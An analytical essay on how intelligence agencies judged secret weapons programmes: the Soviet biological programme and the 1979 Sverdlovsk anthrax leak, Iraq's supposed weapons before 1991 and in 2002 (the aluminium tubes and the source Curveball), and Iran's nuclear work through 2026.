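Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that these messages had not influenced the decision to expand. He adds that over the next twenty years Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed American programme. This should have made the programme's existence seem much less likely, but the KGB kept telling scientists that it was real.

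### What analysts could see before 1989

Western analysts had satellite photographs of suspicious plants, but the civilian industry had similar plants. Standby plants were even harder to judge because, in peacetime, a factory reserved for wartime production looks much like one with too few orders.

Analysts could also look for scientists who had stopped publishing. Moodie, Loeb and colleagues (2008), in *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs*, recommend comparing the number of scientists in a country with the number of papers they publish, and list seven other signs of a hidden programme. Biologists who never publish may be making weapons, but they may also be doing defensive research, which the convention allows and armed forces often keep secret. Some Soviet laboratories may also have had little worth publishing, because biology there had still not recovered from Stalin's persecution of geneticists. Moodie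 and colleagues accept that such signs prove nothing by themselves, and want analysts to use them to decide where to look harder.

Émigrés provided rumours, mostly at second hand. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects declassified reports about a mysterious accident in Sverdlovsk in 1979. One came from two dentists who had heard about it from doctors they knew. Other people had heard of a gas explosion, or an explosion at a chemical factory. Reported deaths ranged from 40 to 2,000.

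Émigrés' accounts also became weaker evidence as news of the accident spread. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, close to the émigré community, first reported the accident in October 1979, and by February 1980 large West German and British papers were reporting it too. After that, anyone leaving the Soviet Union might simply have read about it. In March the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated translations of two articles from the German tabloid *Bild* and treated their details as further support for a weapons accident. The articles may have been based on accounts from the same few émigrés the agency had already heard from.

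### The dispute over Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg. When rumours reached American analysts, they went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. They found roadblocks, decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

In October 1979 the CIA thought the evidence too thin to blame illegal weapons. By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency was writing that the evidence "points strongly to an illegal store of biological agents." In 1981 a working group of analysts found a "high probability" that the Soviets still had some anthrax for use in war, but called it only "possible" that they still had an active programme at Sverdlovsk.

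Soviet officials said that people had eaten contaminated meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and local vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. Even if the disease had escaped from a laboratory, the laboratory might have been doing defensive research.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted the American account. The analysts believed that a first group of victims had breathed in the anthrax and that a later group had eaten meat from animals it had infected, which would explain why the deaths went on for weeks. Meselson found no one in the reports who had fallen ill from eating meat, which made him suspect the sources. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April told him he had noticed nothing unusual.

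The agencies had also damaged their own credibility. In a 1982 estimate they concluded that the Soviet Union was supplying its allies in South-East Asia with a toxin weapon known as "yellow rain". Investigators, Meselson among them, later found no good evidence for this. Outsiders who had rejected that false accusation therefore had some reason to doubt the true one the agencies were making in the same period.

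In 1986 Soviet health officials gave Meselson a fuller version of the meat story, and in April 1988 he arranged for them to present it in the United States. He called it "completely plausible." In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memo written that week for the CIA's deputy director, Einsel (1988) agreed that the story was plausible but pointed to oddities in the officials' own figures. Nearly all the victims were adults, two-thirds were men, and no household had more than one case.

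Families eat together, so contaminated meat should have caused several cases in some households, whereas infection at or near work would probably have caused about one case per household. These figures therefore helped distinguish between the two explanations, and they came from the Soviets, who were trying to hide the accident. According to a CIA report from the following month, the Soviets replied that the man of the house always got the largest portion of meat.

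The source of the anthrax became clear after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President Bush that the anthrax had come from an accident at a weapons site. Meselson was finally able to take a team to the city that June, and he returned in 1993. Tissue slides from the autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax.

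Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been and published the result in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city, and animals had died farther south along the same line. The strip ran parallel to the wind that had been blowing shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that black-market meat would not explain.

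| | Soviet account, 1986–88 | American account, 1986 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Contaminated meat | Leak into the air from a military site | Leak into the air from a military site |
| Deaths | 64 | Hundreds, according to reports | At least 68 |
| Amount released | None | Up to 10 kg | Still disputed |

The Soviets had lied about the cause but reported nearly the right number of deaths. The Americans were right about the cause, but their death toll was probably several times too high. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, however, still gives a range of 66 to 300 deaths. Meselson had also found a real flaw in the American account. Its second group of meat-eaters probably never existed, because nearly all the victims had been exposed at about the same time.

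The amount of anthrax released mattered because it was evidence of what Compound 19 was for. Meselson estimated at most a gram, little enough that it could have come from defensive research. American specialists thought it must have been pounds, and one recalled that he and his colleagues "hooted" at Meselson's figure. People who had worked in the programme settled the argument, which the map could not, by describing a production plant at the site where maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Even so, a senior Russian general still denied in 1998 that the site was responsible.

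### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's main research institutes until he defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Zilinskas to March. Pasechnik was the first senior member of the programme to reach the West, and he could give names and places for others to check.

In March 1990 the American and British governments asked the Soviet government to close the programme. Over the next sixteen months their leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that it existed, but Politburo papers that came to light later show that he knew about it.

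British and American teams visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Alibek was one of their hosts. That December he joined a Soviet delegation to former American weapons sites. By his own account, he realised there that the KGB's story of a secret American programme was false. He left for the United States in 1992.

Alibek knew far more about the organisation as a whole than Pasechnik did. Wampler and Blanton judge in hindsight that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the problem. Moodie and colleagues write that the United States was surprised by how right it had been. This surprise could have had very serious consequences. Zilinskas thinks that all the NATO countries were poorly prepared to defend themselves against biological weapons.

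However, both men came from Biopreparat, so they were much better witnesses to its laboratories than to the army's plans. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former scientists how the armed forces would have used the weapons, they got educated guesses based on what military colleagues had let slip, and many guessed that the target was China.

Later access confirmed the size of the programme and corrected some of the more alarming claims about it. An American team visited the large plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in 1995, and Western aid programmes to convert the civilian sites gave outsiders regular access to them. Alibek had described intercontinental missiles with biological warheads, but Leitenberg reports that no evidence of such a warhead has been found, and that the delivery systems the Soviets built could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska.

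### Why so large a programme achieved so little

Before 1989, analysts underestimated how many plants and people the programme had. If they had known the true numbers, they might well have overestimated what it could do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that success in making a biological weapon depends on how a programme organises and manages its people, since much of the skill is tacit, and that materials, equipment and published research are not enough. She later expanded the article into a book, drawing on interviews with former weapons scientists and two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan.

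Her best example is the transfer of the Soviet anthrax work to Stepnogorsk after the Sverdlovsk accident. The Soviets were moving their own project between their own plants, with no foreign embargo to hinder them, yet the production process was not complete until the early 1980s, and large-scale tests of the weapon began only in the late 1980s. The Stepnogorsk plant had a nominal capacity of 300 tons in 220 days. An analyst who obtained that figure in 1984, for example, would have been right about the plant but wrong to infer that the Soviets had a tested weapon.

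The programme as a whole shows a similar gap. She writes that by the 1960s the Soviets had achieved about as much as the Americans, despite starting twenty years earlier. After 1972 they spent enormous sums on genetic engineering but in twenty years produced no weapon based on it. Leitenberg likewise found that the weapons stockpiled in 1990 still contained only traditional agents.

She blames this on several things. The KGB, the Communist Party and the official trade unions had people in every facility and interfered in the science. Staff who feared punishment falsified results. Distance and secrecy kept people at one site from learning what those at another had worked out. The convention had no inspectors, but it helped slow learning by driving the work into secrecy.

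Four scholars reviewed the book in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016). They admired it but raised some good objections. Jacques Hymans complained that she never clearly defines success. He noted that if the wind had been blowing the other way in 1979, the leak from Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people, years before the Soviets had what she would call a weapon. She replied that a weapon must include a means of delivery that can cause mass casualties, that the American and Soviet programmes both met this standard, and that the leak was an accident involving a product still under development.

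This answers the question of definition but not Hymans's worry. An army needs a weapon it can store, aim and rely on, and her evidence shows how hard that was to make. Officials who protect a city have less reason to be reassured, because an unfinished product accidentally killed at least 68 people.

Hymans also asked how such a badly run programme had achieved anything. He suggested that its size and disorder may have helped by giving scientists somewhere to hide from Moscow. She credited a few institute directors who protected their staff from interference, and said that their successes did not spread. Alexander Montgomery objected that a programme with so many faults is a poor test of whether a more competent one could use genetic engineering to produce new weapons. This seems to me the most serious difficulty in applying her findings to the future.

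All five of her cases are also programmes that outsiders eventually discovered. Lynn Eden, who introduced the exchange, wondered whether the argument would still hold with new gene-editing tools, and people now ask the same about AI.

### What is known about Russia now

Public judgements about Russia still rest heavily on the Soviet programme. Outsiders came to know the civilian sites well, and Leitenberg is satisfied that the sites converted with Western aid moved to legitimate work. The Ministry of Defence has never opened its three main biological institutes to outsiders. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officers who had run the programme, but they kept their posts. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials withdrew Yeltsin's admission and claimed that all the Soviet work had been defensive.

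Zilinskas thinks that the military institutes probably still have the old cultures and that the written procedures are in government archives. He calls both assumptions reasonable but cannot confirm either. He and Leitenberg also point to a February 2012 article in which Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the more distant future. The article is weak evidence of a programme, but it was alarming coming from the leader of a country with this history.

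Written procedures last for decades, but practical skills are lost unless people pass them on. A scientist who was 35 when the Soviet programme officially ended in 1992 is 69 now. If Russia has kept the capability, younger people must have learned the work from older ones, most likely inside the closed institutes. In 2024 the Washington Post published satellite photographs of extensive new construction at one of these institutes, in Sergiev Posad near Moscow. The new laboratories could be for weapons or for defence against disease, and analysts have much the same difficulty telling which from photographs as their predecessors did in the 1970s.

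The Soviet record justifies starting with a high prior probability that Russia is hiding something, but it is not evidence of what anyone has done since 1992. The American agencies wrote in 2026 that Russia probably maintains the knowledge and capability to make traditional biological weapons. They may have had secret sources, but a reader without access to those sources has mostly the history to go on. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into the military sites. Its negotiators then argued over the terms until the talks collapsed in 1996.

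## Iraq's weapons programmes, 1991 to 2003

American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons twice, in opposite directions. Before the Gulf War of 1991 they greatly underestimated its nuclear and biological programmes. In October 2002, largely as a result of that mistake, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had no such weapons except some chemical munitions left over from before 1991, and it was not making any.

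### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, while Iraq occupied Kuwait, the agencies had seen no sign of a formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme and judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), written for a presidential inquiry led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, describes how evidence from defectors and other sources proved them wrong after the war. Iraq had been trying several methods of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the type of uranium atom that bombs need, and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had thought.

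In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began inspecting Iraq's nuclear work, and a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, began inspecting its other banned weapons. Iraq hid what it could from both. The inspectors were more intrusive than Saddam Hussein had expected, and that summer he ordered his officials to secretly destroy his undeclared chemical and biological stocks. In August 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted to having made 30,165 litres of biological agent before the Gulf War, while American analysts had thought it might have made up to 1,000 litres.

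Analysts learned from these discoveries that Iraq lied well and that a lack of evidence might mean little. The secret destruction also left recorded weapons unaccounted for, and the records looked the same as they would if Iraq had hidden the weapons. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating and the inspectors left. The CIA then had no dedicated sources of its own in the country reporting on the weapons.

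| | American view before the 1991 war | What emerged later | American view in October 2002 | What investigators found after 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Probably no weapon until the late 1990s | Iraq had been much closer to a bomb | Iraq was rebuilding its programme | The programme ended in 1991 |
| Biological | Up to 1,000 litres of agent | Iraq had made 30,165 litres | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991–92 and had no mobile plants |
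| Chemical | Analysts missed much of the work on VX, a nerve agent | Iraq had made more VX than it first admitted | Iraq had 100 to 500 tons and was making more | Iraq destroyed its hidden stocks in 1991 and did not resume production |

### The estimate of October 2002

For some years the agencies stayed fairly cautious. In December 2000 they wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme, and through 2001 they saw no evidence of large-scale chemical production.

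On 9 September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* notes that the agencies had never written one devoted to the subject. They normally take several months to produce an estimate, but they had three weeks for this one and settled their differences in a single long meeting.

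The agencies dropped most of their earlier caution in the resulting document, the CIA's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). They stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. They had high confidence in the chemical and biological judgements and moderate confidence in the nuclear one. On the same pages, they admitted that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes.

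American and British troops invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for over a year, first under David Kay and later under Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector. It published its findings in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), usually called the Duelfer report. Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that Duelfer told senators Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war. According to RFE/RL, he could not entirely rule out that some material had left the country before the invasion, but he judged that no stocks remained. His team could go anywhere in occupied Iraq and question captured officials, so its failure to find weapons was far stronger evidence of their absence than UNSCOM's had been. The agencies had, however, been right that Iraq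 had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency agreed. Most agencies came to regard the purchases as "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme, and the nuclear judgement rested mainly on them.

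The rival explanation was that the tubes were casings for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket, which Iraq had copied from an Italian design. In 1996 Iraq had told the IAEA that it made these rockets from the same alloy. The tubes it was now trying to buy had exactly the same dimensions as the earlier ones, including wall thickness.

The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were probably for rockets. Its experts considered them too narrow and their walls too thick for a good centrifuge. Iraq could have used them, but would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year. The carbon-fibre design it had built with German help before 1991 was four to five times as productive. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department and added that Iraq was buying the tubes in huge quantities and with unusually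 little secrecy. The IAEA also thought they were for rockets.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons such as rockets, judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were rocket casings. This made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. But the WMD Commission learned that the center's two main rocket analysts had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

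CIA analysts had focused mostly on whether the aluminium tubes could work in a centrifuge. This showed that a nuclear programme could explain the purchase, but the purchase's value as evidence also depended on how likely Iraq was to buy the tubes without one. Iraq was already making rockets that used such tubes, so it would probably have wanted them either way, and the purchase should have barely changed the estimated odds of a nuclear programme.

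The supporting arguments had the same weakness. Iraq had asked for very precise manufacturing, which seemed excessive for a rocket, but the Energy Department pointed out that inexperienced engineers often over-specify parts when they copy a design. Iraq was paying up to $17.50 a tube, which the agencies considered a high price until an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for less precise tubes.

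When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts at the CIA and the Army center called this a cover story and treated it as further evidence of a nuclear purpose. Iraq would have said the same whether or not it was true. Treating the denial as evidence for a centrifuge programme also implies that a confession would have been evidence against one, which is absurd.

Duelfer's team concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The rockets were inaccurate, and engineers who were afraid of their superiors had tightened the tubes' specifications in the hope of improving accuracy. Some details did not fit this explanation neatly. For example, in the months before the war Iraq accepted lower-quality tubes made domestically while still trying to buy better ones abroad. But the team found no centrifuge design that used the tubes, and the former head of Iraq's enrichment programme thought such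 a machine impractical.

The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The department based this on Iraq's attempts to buy other equipment and on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger. The documents behind the Niger story were crude forgeries, and one referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday. The CIA would not have reached its conclusion without the tubes. A reader who saw that the two agreed could easily miss that the Energy Department had rejected the evidence the CIA considered essential.

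### Curveball

The judgement on biological weapons was based almost entirely on the claims of one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad, code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. The service would not let Americans question him. It sent its notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose human-intelligence branch passed on nearly 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check his credibility.

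His story made sense to the CIA's weapons analysts because mobile plants would be a good way to evade inspectors. American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work. But he might have made the story up to get asylum. A chemical engineer could describe a workable plant whether or not Iraq had built one, so the technical detail was much weaker evidence than it looked.

Intelligence services also had specific reasons to doubt him. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, though his handlers had told the Americans that he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers were supposed to take. CIA analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to deceive satellites. In April 2002 another service, which believed much of what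 he said, warned that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

The strongest dissent came from the CIA's own operations officers, who deal with human sources. Over lunch in the autumn of 2002, one of their division chiefs asked a representative of the foreign intelligence service for access to Curveball. The division chief later said that the representative had called Curveball "crazy" and worried that he was a fabricator. On 19 December an officer from the division argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst defended him just as forcefully and prevailed. The WMD Commission found that the criticism became milder as it rose through the agency, and senior officials later gave conflicting accounts of what they had heard.

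Nobody passed the doubts on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, although he spent days trying to remove weak material from his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The National Security Archive notes that his claim about Iraq's biological weapons relied mainly on Curveball.

The agencies said multiple sources had reported the mobile plants, but three of the four had supplied only one report each. One of these three took back his story in October 2003. Another had come to the Americans through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in a May 2002 notice that he was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, and the agencies used it in their estimate that October.

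Most of the apparent confirmation was therefore Curveball repeating himself. An analyst who treated 100 of his reports as independent, and each as only 10% more likely if the plants existed than if they did not, would have multiplied the odds that the plants existed by almost 14,000. Nobody did this calculation, but a stream of briefings can have a similar effect on readers. The commission thought that the President's daily intelligence brief had given a false impression of certainty in this way. Allied services also exchanged reports without revealing their sources, which helps explain why so many of them agreed about Iraq.

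UNSCOM's failed searches should have counted as at least weak evidence against the claim that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes. A CIA memo drew the opposite conclusion: "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden."

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his government job in 1995, the year he said the secret work began. He claimed he was present at an accident that killed 12 people in 1998, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. American and allied forces found two trailers that the CIA called probable mobile weapons plants, but the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. Two analysts who had pressed for corrections to the agency's biological and chemical assessments told the commission that they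 had to leave their office.

### Scientists, know-how and factories

The third strand of evidence was that Iraq still had many of the people and factories it would need. The agencies wrote that it was bringing its nuclear specialists back together and trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, which a centrifuge plant requires. They also wrote that it was expanding chlorine production, apparently beyond civilian needs, and that veterans of the old chemical weapons programme were managing important chemical plants.

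Much of this evidence was likely even if Iraq had given up its weapons. A government that destroys its stocks still has the scientists who made them, and in Iraq the state was their natural employer. Countries without chemical weapons also need chlorine to treat their water. The likelihood ratio for such evidence is therefore close to 1, though it may be slightly above 1 because a government that wants weapons has more reason to keep its specialists together.

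The State Department's intelligence bureau made a similar objection about the nuclear programme. It accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the relevant capabilities, but did not think the activities made "a compelling case" that Iraq had a full programme. On chemical weapons, analysts at the Army's ground intelligence center preferred an older and lower estimate of the stockpile, 10 to 100 tons, but nobody filed a formal dissent on their behalf.

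Duelfer's team found that Iraq's nuclear expertise had been decaying since 1991. Many scientists had gone abroad as the economy declined, though Saddam had raised the pay of those who stayed. The chlorine plants were corroded, and the whole country was short of chlorine. The team interviewed 30 of about 60 leading chemical weapons scientists, and all 30 denied having worked on chemical weapons since 1990. Their denials are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the lack of any weapons made after 1991.

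Know-how was better evidence of how quickly Iraq could restart its weapons programmes. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes the Duelfer report's finding that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild his weapons. American analysts had made a similar judgement in 1998, writing that Iraq could begin limited chemical production within weeks of the end of sanctions and intrusive inspections. They probably overrated Iraq's run-down chemical industry. In 2002 they turned this judgement about Iraq's capability into a claim about the weapons it already had.

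Analysts estimated the size of Iraq's chemical stockpile partly by arithmetic. The lower figure, 100 tons, came from earlier estimates of what Iraq might have made with chemicals it had not accounted for. The upper figure, 500 tons, was based on factors such as the size of Iraq's stocks before 1991.

The claim that Iraq had added much of the stockpile in the past year came mainly from satellite photographs of tanker trucks, of a type that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts began to see more of these trucks in March 2002. That month, the United States also began photographing many more sites, including ammunition depots it had not regularly covered before, so the number of trucks may not have increased. Imagery analysts later concluded that the activity at one of the most suspicious sites was ordinary maintenance and supply.

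Some chemical weapons analysts had been coming to think that Iraq had little left. One told the WMD Commission that Curveball's reports changed their minds, because a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Curveball, a single unreliable source, had thus raised confidence in two of the three main judgements.

### Vogel's criticism of bioweapons analysis

Iraq was an extreme case of a habit that Kathleen Vogel has criticised more generally. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013), she wrote that American agencies assess biological weapons mainly by materials, equipment and published knowledge, and tend to neglect tacit skill, teamwork and the conditions in a particular laboratory.

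One of her examples is the poliovirus that scientists at Stony Brook, New York, built from commercially available materials in 2002. Many people feared that terrorists could copy the work from the published article. But the scientists had struggled to prepare one of the ingredients until they learned to tell by sight and other senses when it was ready. Others who had the materials and the written instructions, but not this skill, failed to repeat the experiment.

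Vogel wants analysts to study specific people in specific places, working in teams that include social scientists as well as biologists. She notes that one response to the WMD Commission's recommendations was a new panel of outside life-science experts. In her view, this gave the agencies more of the technical knowledge they already favoured.

Her approach would have helped with some parts of the Iraq estimate but probably not with others. The agencies wrote that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents. Even the Soviet Union had never turned genetic engineering into a weapon, so analysts had good reason to doubt that a poorer country under sanctions had got far. The contractors' test of Curveball's design also did not show whether an Iraqi crew could run such a plant on a trailer. But Iraq had made anthrax and other agents in quantity before 1991, and some of the people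 who made them were still in the country. An analyst who looked closely at their tacit skills might have become more worried.

### The inquiries and Jervis's reply

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's major judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. It called the Army center's work on the tubes a "serious lapse", and the WMD Commission later agreed.

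A British review under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, came out the same month. It found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had made the strongest claims the available intelligence could support, without making clear how limited that intelligence was. Several of Britain's main human sources had proved unreliable or doubtful. Butler still considered the British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa well founded, because it did not depend on the forged documents. Duelfer's team found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

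The Robb-Silberman commission reported in March 2005 that the American intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The commission found analysts' suspicion of Iraq understandable given the country's record, but blamed them for letting it harden until they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. In twelve years, analysts had not written a single paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons.

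Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the inquiries had made the mistake look more avoidable than it was. He thought the belief in active Iraqi programmes was the most reasonable inference from the evidence at the time. Better analysis, in his view, would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the truth. Saddam had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before, and few people could see why he would endure ruinous sanctions, which he could apparently have ended by cooperating, if he had nothing to hide.

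Duelfer's team found that Saddam wanted to escape sanctions but also to look strong to his enemies at home and abroad. He kept the truth from most of his own side. When he told his senior commanders in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, they were surprised, and some still did not believe him. If the CIA had recruited one of these generals, he might have reported in good faith that Iraq had chemical weapons.

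Jervis and the commission disagree less than they seem to. Suppose that in 2002 an analyst put the chance of hidden weapons at 75% (an invented figure), based only on Iraq's history. If the new evidence had a likelihood ratio near 1, the estimate should have stayed at about 75%, which counts as "probably" on today's American scale. Readers would then have known that there was a one in four chance of no weapons, and that the case rested mostly on what Iraq had done years before.

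Jervis's defence is more convincing for chemical weapons than for the aluminium tubes. Nobody outside Saddam's inner circle could easily have learned that he had destroyed his chemical stocks, but an analyst could have looked up the dimensions of the rocket.

### The dispute over political pressure

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement. All the analysts it interviewed denied that this had happened, as had those questioned by a CIA ombudsman. Rovner (2012), a political scientist at the US Naval War College, disagrees. He blames the flawed estimates on "a complete collapse in intelligence-policy relations" and argues that pressure before the war changed how the agencies interpreted worst-case scenarios.

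The analysts' denials that they were pressured are weak evidence, because people who had given in to pressure would probably deny it too, and might not have noticed it. One Energy Department analyst denied any pressure, but conceded that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

Pressure for a war with Iraq can hardly explain the biological judgement or the dispute over the tubes, because both came too early. The agencies raised their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, under President Clinton, after Curveball began to talk. The dispute over the tubes began in the spring of 2001, before the attacks of 11 September. The chemical judgement became firmer only in 2002, and analysts told the commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon have to face the weapons. The prospect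 of war probably had more influence on that judgement, even if nobody ordered the analysts to reach it.

The commission was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The public version of the estimate was more confident than the classified one. The classified text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omits "We judge that". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the wording that the public version left out.

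### What the error cost

About 4,500 American and 179 British service personnel died in the war and occupation. Iraq Body Count, a project that tallies reported deaths, recorded more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians killed by the end of 2011. The Congressional Research Service put the cost to the American government at about $815 billion by 2014.

How much of this to blame on the intelligence depends on what President Bush would have done without it. An essay on E-International Relations quotes Jervis as arguing that the administration had already made up its mind, so the intelligence failure did not cause the invasion. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* notes that the public campaign for war began before the agencies wrote the estimate, and that Bush had not read all of it. But Congress voted to authorise force less than two weeks after the agencies finished it,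 and Britain's government had to persuade its parliament. A more candid estimate might have lost Bush some of this support, though nobody can say whether that would have stopped him.

The underestimate before 1991 could also have been dangerous. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to the bombing and inspections that ended his nuclear programme. Without the invasion, he might have had a bomb years before American analysts expected one. The failure of 2002 damaged public trust in American intelligence and made analysts more careful when they judged Iran's nuclear work.

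## Iran's nuclear knowledge, 2003 to 2026

In November 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Since then Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear plants in two campaigns, and Israel has killed many of its nuclear scientists. Analysts can see much of the damage from above. They have far more difficulty estimating how long Iran would now need to make a bomb, because inspectors have lost track of its enriched uranium and nobody outside Iran can measure what its surviving scientists know how to do.

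### The 2007 estimate

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Under pressure, Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and cooperate with the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectors. A month later the IAEA reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and activities, but that there was "no evidence" linking them to weapons.

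American analysts were more suspicious, and in 2005 they judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), a think tank. A June 2007 draft reached much the same conclusion. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes how new intelligence then arrived and the analysts reviewed their work before the agency heads could approve it.

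The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate "Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities" opened with the high-confidence judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. A footnote limited "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and secret uranium work. This definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment plants, which worried the Bush administration most because they could one day supply the material for a bomb. President Bush called the opening "eye-popping" and thought the estimate had done harm.

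The rest of the estimate was more guarded. World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons* reproduces the published text, in which the analysts judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a nuclear weapon. They thought Iran had stopped its weapons work mainly because of international pressure, and they no longer claimed to know whether it intended to build a weapon. Treverton argues that they should have answered the wider question of how worried to be about all of Iran's nuclear work, or prominently warned readers about what they had left out.

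In *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2008) objected that the government had published only a summary, without the evidence, so outsiders could not tell why the analysts had changed their minds. The objection was fair because, although the agencies had begun after the 2002 Iraq estimate to make the services that collect intelligence formally review their sources, the public could not check the result.

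The main judgement has held up well. General Ronald Burgess, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, endorsed it in 2010 but added that "we don't know what we don't know." Senior officials repeated it through early 2012, and in March 2025 the agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003.

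### The stolen archive and the IAEA's findings

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a tonne of nuclear records, on paper and compact discs. The documents described the Amad Plan, a project to build five warheads. They also showed that officials decided in 2003 which parts to shut down and which to continue under cover of ordinary research.

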